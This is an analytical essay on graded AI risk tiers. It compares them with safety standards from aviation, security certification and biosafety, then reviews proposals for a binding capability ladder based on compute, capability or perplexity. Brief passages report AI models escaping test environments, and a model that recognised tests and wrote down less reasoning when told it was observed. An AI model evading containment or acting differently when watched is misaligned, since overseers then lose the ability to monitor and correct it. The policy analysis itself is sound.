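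A developer makes the same mistake if it concludes that its model is safe because it has installed every ASL-3 safeguard. AI tiers are also less definite than SILs, because each SIL sets a target failure rate that an engineer can meet or miss, and AI tiers set none.

### Grades of effort

The current standard for aviation software, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels according to what would happen to the aircraft if it failed. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists how many objectives a developer must meet at each level and how many of those need an independent check.

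| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | With an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The steps are very uneven. Moving from D to C adds 36 objectives, while moving from B to A adds only two, though it also adds 12 independent checks. This doesn't mislead aircraft designers, because the letter specifies the work required of the developer, not how many errors will remain.

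It is unclear whether the extra work at each level produces safer software. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, looked for evidence about the standard's predecessor, which had the same five levels. He found no public figures for the defect rate at Level A, or for any difference between the levels. The one comparison he cites, by Andy German, used automated code inspection and found no significant difference in anomalies between Levels A and B.

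Yet the system as a whole seemed to work. With more than 22,000 certified jets in service, Daniels could find no passenger aircraft whose destruction investigators had blamed on software failure. That was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Those crashes fit his observation that aircraft software usually causes trouble by doing what its designers asked for in a situation they had not foreseen. Adding more objectives for checking the code against its requirements would not catch this kind of problem.

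So a graduated standard can have an excellent record even if nobody can show that one level is safer than the next. But it is hard to know how much the levels contributed to that record. Daniels quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who thought that safety culture, experience and conservatism probably contributed too. AI companies have had much less time to develop any of these. Daniels also worried that if nobody knows which part of a standard works, somebody cutting costs may remove the part that matters. He proposed checking the same software to several levels and counting the defects found at each. AI developers could do something similar by attacking one model under the safeguards of two adjacent tiers.

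The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smartcards, has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, a laboratory tests the product against its specification without needing the developer's help. At EAL7, the developer must also supply a formally verified design. The current text, Common Criteria (2022), describes the levels as a scale that balances assurance against the cost and feasibility of getting it. An EAL specifies how rigorously evaluators examine a product, not what the product does. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) explains that a product with a higher EAL is not necessarily more secure than one with a lower EAL, unless both have the same necessary security features.

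Unlike most such schemes, this one has enough public records to test. *sec-certs* (2023) matched thousands of certificates to a database of known security flaws, leaving out smartcards because their makers rarely report flaws there. The correlation between a product's level and its number of flaws was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. It would be clearly negative if higher levels meant fewer flaws. Products with higher levels did tend to have less severe flaws on average, with a correlation of −0.28. *sec-certs* calls correlations of about this size strong, but the level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in severity ranks (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The companies that pay for a higher level may also be more careful to begin with.

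Other critics found that the scheme's claims were exaggerated. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, complained of "grade inflation" in how its documents described the levels, which he attributed to a fear that people would think assurance impossibly difficult. According to Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office criticised the body that runs the American scheme for providing no evidence that evaluation made products more secure. In *SoK*, Patel (2026), a former product evaluator, lists several serious flaws that researchers found in products certified at high levels. He stresses that a certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration, so buyers can't use it to judge the next software update.

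The United States has since replaced the seven grades of scrutiny with one detailed set of requirements for each product category, such as network devices, which every product in that category must meet. These requirements depend on what the product does, so they are quite different from a compute threshold.

Anthropic based its labels loosely on biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4 depending on the organism and the planned work. A laboratory can test a blood sample for HIV at level 2 but needs stricter precautions to grow the virus in large amounts. These grades draw on long experience of which organisms have infected laboratory staff, and how. Even so, a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS in a level 4 laboratory in 2003. Critics often complain that the United States has no complete national count of laboratory infections, so nobody can calculate an accident rate for each level.

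### Why risk matrices misrank hazards

All these schemes grade one thing at a time. A risk matrix combines two, usually likelihood on one side of a grid and severity on the other. Each cell gets a rating such as low, medium or high. Companies and armed forces use risk matrices widely. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

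For example, suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. Splitting each scale at 0.5 gives four cells. The cell where both are above 0.5 is labeled high, the cell where both are below it is labeled low, and the other two are labeled medium.

- Every hazard in the high cell has a risk of at least 0.25.
- Every hazard in the low cell has a risk of at most 0.25.
- A hazard in a medium cell can have a risk anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

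The matrix can reliably rank two hazards only when one is rated high and the other low. Two hazards with the same rating can fall in either order, and so can a medium hazard and any other. For example, a medium hazard of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 is smaller than a low one of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If hazards fall evenly across the grid, the matrix can reliably rank a random pair only 12.5% of the time (2 × ¼ × ¼).

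Adding cells to a risk matrix helps less than one might expect, because the hazards within a cell still differ and many cells share a rating. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) notes that many people believe the ratings reflect an underlying numerical order. Cox showed that they can do so only if the designer follows certain rules, such as never letting a cell with the lowest rating share an edge with a cell that has the highest.

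A risk matrix can also rank the smaller of two risks as the larger. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, rated with a US military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix ranks the second as worse, although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week. Cox found that such errors are most likely when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, and that a matrix can then do worse than chance.

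In AI too, severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Most company tiers grade capability alone, so they are not matrices, but the same problem arises when somebody compares tiers across domains. Suppose a model at the High level in biology adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 20,000 people, and a model at High in cybersecurity adds a 1 in 50 yearly chance of one that kills 2,000. The expected deaths are 20 a year for the first and 40 for the second. A company that ranked them by worst outcome would protect against the smaller expected loss first. It might have good reasons to fear one very large disaster more than several smaller ones, but nobody could tell from the shared label that it had made this choice.

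People also tend to avoid the extreme categories when they rate risks. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, lists this tendency, called centring bias, among the known flaws of risk matrices in its report on a review of 30 papers that recommended and used them. A committee choosing among several AI tiers could have the same tendency and use the top tier too seldom.

### What AI developers cannot calibrate

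An industry can correct a bad scale if accidents are frequent enough to count. Koessler and colleagues name the lack of incident data as one reason AI risk estimates are unreliable. The absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If 300 frontier models had each run for a year without a catastrophe, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 1% per model. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched aimed for less than one in ten million. Supporting that figure by experience alone would take about 30 million model-years, and models change completely within a year.

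Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm instead. Some such incidents occurred in the summer of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in and the escapes from test environments. To turn these into a rate, a company would also have to publish how many agents it ran, for how long and under what controls. That rate would help with tiers for loss of control but not for biological weapons, where a model's contribution to a failed plot may never be discovered.

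Compute thresholds avoid vague wording. A developer can state its training total to two significant figures, and a court can compare it with 10^25. But this precision is misleading because compute is only a loose proxy for danger. Suppose scores on a test of dangerous skills rise by 4 points for each doubling of compute. A model 10% above the threshold would then score about half a point more than one exactly on it, while two models with the same compute could easily differ by ten points because of their training data. Such a small difference in compute therefore has almost no bearing on danger. This does little harm while the threshold only selects models for a closer look, but it does more if people begin to treat the models above the threshold as the dangerous ones.

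### Starting from the risk

Deriving capability thresholds from an explicit limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues propose, would also make tiers comparable across domains. If every domain used the same unit, such as expected deaths, a High rating in biology and a High rating in cybersecurity would stand for similar amounts of risk. They warn that thresholds set without this step may accidentally allow different levels of risk, which wastes safety effort on the lesser danger. They also criticise companies for usually asking whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and rarely asking how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict, for example where society already has good defences.

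The obvious reply is that the numbers would be no firmer than the words. An estimate of biological risk has to combine several steps, and Koessler and colleagues give the example of separate assessors for devising a weapon, acquiring materials, scaling up production, formulating the agent and releasing it. Suppose each assessor's figure could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of

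2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would then represent anything between about 1 in 47,000 and 1 in 2,100, a range more than twice as wide as an SIL band. If all five assessors erred in the same direction because they shared a mistaken idea of what attackers can do, the estimate could be off by a factor of 32.

Experts have also been wrong about an easier question. They and skilled forecasters expected AI help to more than double the success rate in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, but the trial found no clear benefit on its main measure. The question was easier because the trial covered only part of the work an attacker would have to do, and the forecasters could read about its conditions in advance.

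A number can also make a weak judgement look scientific. Koessler and colleagues concede that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the estimate they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". There is also no agreed limit to compare the estimate with. They report that the yearly chance regulators accept of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on industry and country.

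They therefore recommend that risk estimates inform capability thresholds without determining them, and that companies base most decisions on those thresholds. They argued that capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. This argument was more convincing in June 2024, when models still failed many of the tests, than it is now, when the biology tests in particular no longer distinguish one model from the next.

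Even so, rough numbers can expose disagreements that words hide. Two assessors may both call a risk "moderate" when one means a 1 in 100 chance and the other means 1 in 10,000. Once they write the figures down, somebody can ask which assumption explains the difference. This works only if the company publishes the range along with the central figure, because an estimate of 1 in 10,000 without a range would be more misleading than "moderate".

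### A tier as a decision rule

The best defence of tiers is that they are meant to set when a developer should act, not to measure risk. They can do this well even if nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Similarly, a voting age of 18 settles who may vote without implying that anyone has measured the maturity of 17-year-olds, and people judge it by whether it settles that question acceptably.

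Some regulators already use tiers like this. In the UK nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three will usually leave a plant in the same band, because the middle band's upper limit is a hundred times its lower limit.

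How much precision a tier needs depends on the cost of acting on it. Let p be the probability that a model has passed a threshold, L the expected loss that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

If the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, the developer should apply them whenever p is above 5%, so it doesn't matter whether p is 20% or 70%. If the next tier's safeguards cost $600 million and would prevent the same loss, the developer should apply them only when p is above 60%, which means applying them at 70% but not at 20%.

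This supports the defence for lower tiers and weakens it for higher ones. The laboratory trial was far too imprecise to assign a model to a tier, but the curve fitted to its results gave about a 40% chance that AI help raised novices' success rate by more than half. That chance would easily justify filters that a company can afford, but would be poor grounds for stopping development for years. Anthropic's experience followed this pattern. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed it, while staff felt pressure to conclude that models had not reached the higher thresholds. A developer also has to guess C and L, but when a safeguard is cheap and the possible loss is huge, those guesses can be badly wrong without changing the decision.

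The defence also works only if nobody later reads the label as a measurement. Redmill noticed that people used "SIL 2" to mean that a system had a certain failure rate, that somebody had assumed it did, or that engineers had followed a certain process. AI labels can cause the same confusion. Anthropic first used "ASL-3" for a class of models and now uses it only for a set of protections, so "an ASL-3 model" could mean a dangerous model or a well-protected one. OpenAI's chief executive announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had hit High, although the company was treating it as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

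Redmill's remedy was to make suppliers state, with any claim about a component's level, how rigorous the development was, who assessed it and how independent they were, what the tests found, and how the product had performed in use. An AI developer announcing a tier could likewise say whether it had ruled the tier in or merely failed to rule it out, which tests decided this, how far wrong they might be, and who outside the company had checked. The tier could keep its simple name, and readers would know how much evidence supported it.

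## Proposals for one ladder that binds every developer

A company's capability tier binds only that company, however openly it explains the evidence for the tier. A developer that stops at a tier its rivals ignore may lose customers, investors and researchers to them, and the dangerous capability will reach the public anyway. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer.

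### Weaker safeguards because of rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each allowed for this problem in their frameworks.

| Company | How rivals can affect its safeguards | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may accept a risk partly because competitors' models already pose similar risks | Get its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report, if the report relies heavily on this argument |
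| OpenAI | It may lower its requirements if a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorously confirm this, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | It may count what rivals' models already allow when it assesses risk, and may accept security that matches theirs | Get its internal governance body to accept the remaining risk |

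OpenAI's written conditions are the strictest, but it may be unable to meet the first, which is to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are weaker. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

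These clauses are reasonable for each company but can be harmful when several use them. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is negligible while three companies all protect their models. It rises to 1% if one stops, 1.1% if two stop and 1.2% if all three do, because an attacker needs only one unguarded model. Once the first company has dropped its safeguards, each of the others adds only 0.1 percentage points by following. After all three have dropped them, the first company would lower the risk by only 0.1 points if it restored its own. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than its rival would slow this decline, but the least careful developer would still determine how far the others' safeguards could fall.

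### Anthropic's map and its regulatory ladder

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic maps capabilities to safeguards. It mostly asks developers for a strong argument that a risk is low. Anthropic believes the map would help manage the risks adequately if every developer followed it.

Because the map is only a recommendation, no outside body judges whether developers follow it, and there is no penalty if they don't. It affects Anthropic mainly through the company's Risk Reports, which are supposed to address any gaps between its protections and the map. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' protection if they have made strong arguments, but Anthropic itself would judge whether they had.

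Anthropic also set a goal of publishing a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposed policies that become stricter as risk increases. It does not appear to have published anything under that name by early December. The nearest equivalent is its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic addressed the framework mainly to the US federal government and said it was more confident about some parts than others. In an essay released with it, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that early government action was at least a year behind the technology.

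Anthropic's framework begins with a single threshold. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which California's revenue test puts in the lower class. Outside evaluators would test models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic wants officials to review the criteria every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with capability thresholds, so graduated tiers would come later.

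In the autumn, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model and support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. This gives the developer a hearing, but it could take longer than an agency order. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic says Congress should do that only in return for a very strong federal standard, and thezvi argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft fell short of one.

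OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules eight days before Anthropic published its framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that the rest of its plan depends on.

### A limit measured in perplexity

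On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure the rungs. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its log-perplexity is

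L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0. OpenAI measures this on text that it has kept out of training, currently a fixed sample of its own computer code.

The table gives Pachocki's figures. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the percentages are e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

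| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
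| Expected models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks go out of date as models master them, while progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, remains informative. He thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, with further limits to follow. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

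OpenAI's chief scientist does not set the first limit or a date for it. His proposal also does not specify the milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. One is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, so a score cannot show which dangerous skill a model has. Another is that laboratories use different test sets and different mixtures of training data.

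Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200 and predict the passage equally well, but the first has a lower loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. The difference in training data is harder to correct, because a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being more capable elsewhere.

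The third weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, including reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Yet by the time of GPT-5.2, OpenAI was preparing for models at its High cyber level. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have required nothing during those years.

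Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Equal drops in perplexity may therefore reflect very different gains in ability, and Pachocki expects small drops to matter more as models approach the minimum.

Even so, perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws. A developer that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute would avoid a compute threshold but not a perplexity limit. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient training.

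### Safeguards before each new limit

Altman and Brockman made Pachocki's idea company policy eight days later. They propose evolving limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Perplexity and other evaluations would help set the thresholds.

Perplexity suits the second proposal better than the first, because a limit on how far AI may exceed people needs a scale that measures both. A model's score for predicting OpenAI's code does not show how far it surpasses a person at research or persuasion. Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

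The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, or how reliably people can tell what a model is doing. That could be hard to pass. Rodriguez reports that outside testers found Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. Altman and Brockman do not set a pass mark, name a judge or say what would happen to a company that went ahead despite failing. They accept that interpreting the standards will require some judgement.

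OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the yearly growth in AI capability, backed by an international authority able to inspect systems and require audits. That proposal was clearer about who should judge than the 2026 post, which proposes no inspector.

### Amodei's five rules

On the same day as Altman and Brockman, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, it would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The government or outside testers would examine models, and the authorities could block those that posed unacceptable risks. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar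 to an employee's.

The fourth rule would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei compares this to a "control rod" in a reactor, in an extract quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Suppose each generation takes 180 days to build and relies on the one before. A 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 40%, to 255 days. If AI cut the build time to 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle 105 days, three and a half times as long as without it. Even if building took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. The rule would therefore have the most effect if AI research accelerated sharply. A company could try to avoid it by dividing a large advance into several models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

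The fifth rule comes closest to a legally binding ladder. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, says the law could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The outline does not specify those limits. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests.

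Anthropic has begun some of this voluntarily. It is trying a 14-day wait, and it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require, which fits his argument that companies will go further if their rivals have to do the same.

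| Proposal | What sets the rungs | Who judges | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's industry-wide map | Dangerous capabilities | Each developer | Nothing |
| Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* | Compute with revenue or research spending, and later capability | Outside evaluators and a government agency | The agency can block or withdraw the model |
| Pachocki's limits | Perplexity and other measures | Not settled | Developers promise not to proceed, with no stated penalty |
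| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | Perplexity and other evaluations | Not settled | Progress should wait for safeguards, with no stated penalty |
| Amodei's five rules | Capability limits, not yet defined | Government agencies or licensed testers | The authorities can block training or deployment |

### Whether a continuous measure removes the boundaries

A limit on perplexity creates a sharp cutoff, even though perplexity varies continuously. A model at 0.701 could go ahead under a limit of 0.70, while one at 0.699 would have to wait for better monitoring. This abrupt change would disappear only if the duty also varied continuously, but Pachocki proposes a stopping point.

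A numerical limit on loss would be harder to dispute than a word such as "severe". A developer can also measure loss throughout pretraining and stop before crossing the limit, whereas it usually tests for dangerous skills after building the model. But developers would have to agree in advance on which level is dangerous, with little evidence to guide them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on OpenAI's figures, says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

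Other disputes would become disputes about measurement. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in recent models that scored below 0.8, and the breakthrough in mathematics came at about 0.76. If the rungs were 0.04 apart and scores from different laboratories were comparable only to within 0.02, the uncertain bands around the rungs would cover the whole scale (2 × 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 1), and nobody could place any model with confidence. The developers would also have to agree on when monitoring had improved enough to lift a limit, which is as open to argument as any safety case.

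### Figures that outsiders cannot check

InfoCom reports that nobody outside OpenAI can verify its perplexity scores, because they come from its private code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that comparable figures from other laboratories are unavailable. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how it measured the scores. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

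A binding limit would also change developers' incentives. They usually want their models to score well, but under this rule a lower score would let them continue development. A developer could, for example, leave code out of pretraining and add it afterwards, so that its base model would score lower on a coding test than the finished product.

Private figures can still support a legal duty if an official can check them. Tax law, for example, depends on company accounts that are open to auditors and tax inspectors but not to the public. To verify perplexity figures, an evaluator inside each company could keep a secret test set, test the base model on it and check what went into training. The evaluator could also check that the company was observing a waiting period. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that, without an evaluator, a data centre training its AI's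 successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

Inside access to a developer may be enough for a regulator that can see the full evidence, but it may not persuade people who see only a redacted report. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which requires AI research to have doubled in speed. METR was then given extensive access and found that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that sceptics complained of a lack of rigour, partly because Anthropic had redacted so much of the public report.

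Even that access may be hard to get. Thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories already give evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Thezvi also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not manipulate.

### Support and opposition

Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that it will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi objects that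 Amodei does not explain how the company would discover it was wrong.

Others fear that a common ladder would protect today's leading companies, which already have the staff to write risk reports and host evaluators. A limit on new models could also preserve their lead. An agreement among competitors to hold back could break competition law, and Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in an earlier essay in September. The *Iron Makes Iron* post agrees that people must keep control of AI development, but warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead to rules that treat any use of AI in AI research as suspect.

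In a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the chief sponsors of three state AI laws asked the frontier laboratories to go beyond legislation and immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework. They called coordinated efforts to slow development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. Amodei welcomes voluntary agreements such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence but argues that one company backing out would be enough to endanger the public. He wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and leaves states free to go further in most areas.

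President Trump opposes broad restrictions and argues that strict rules could let China catch up. The Democrats' gains in the November elections may lead to a confrontation over this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, and the new Congress meets in January. An American law would not bind developers in China, so Amodei proposes tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the US lead while American companies slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei made a similar argument in September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development.
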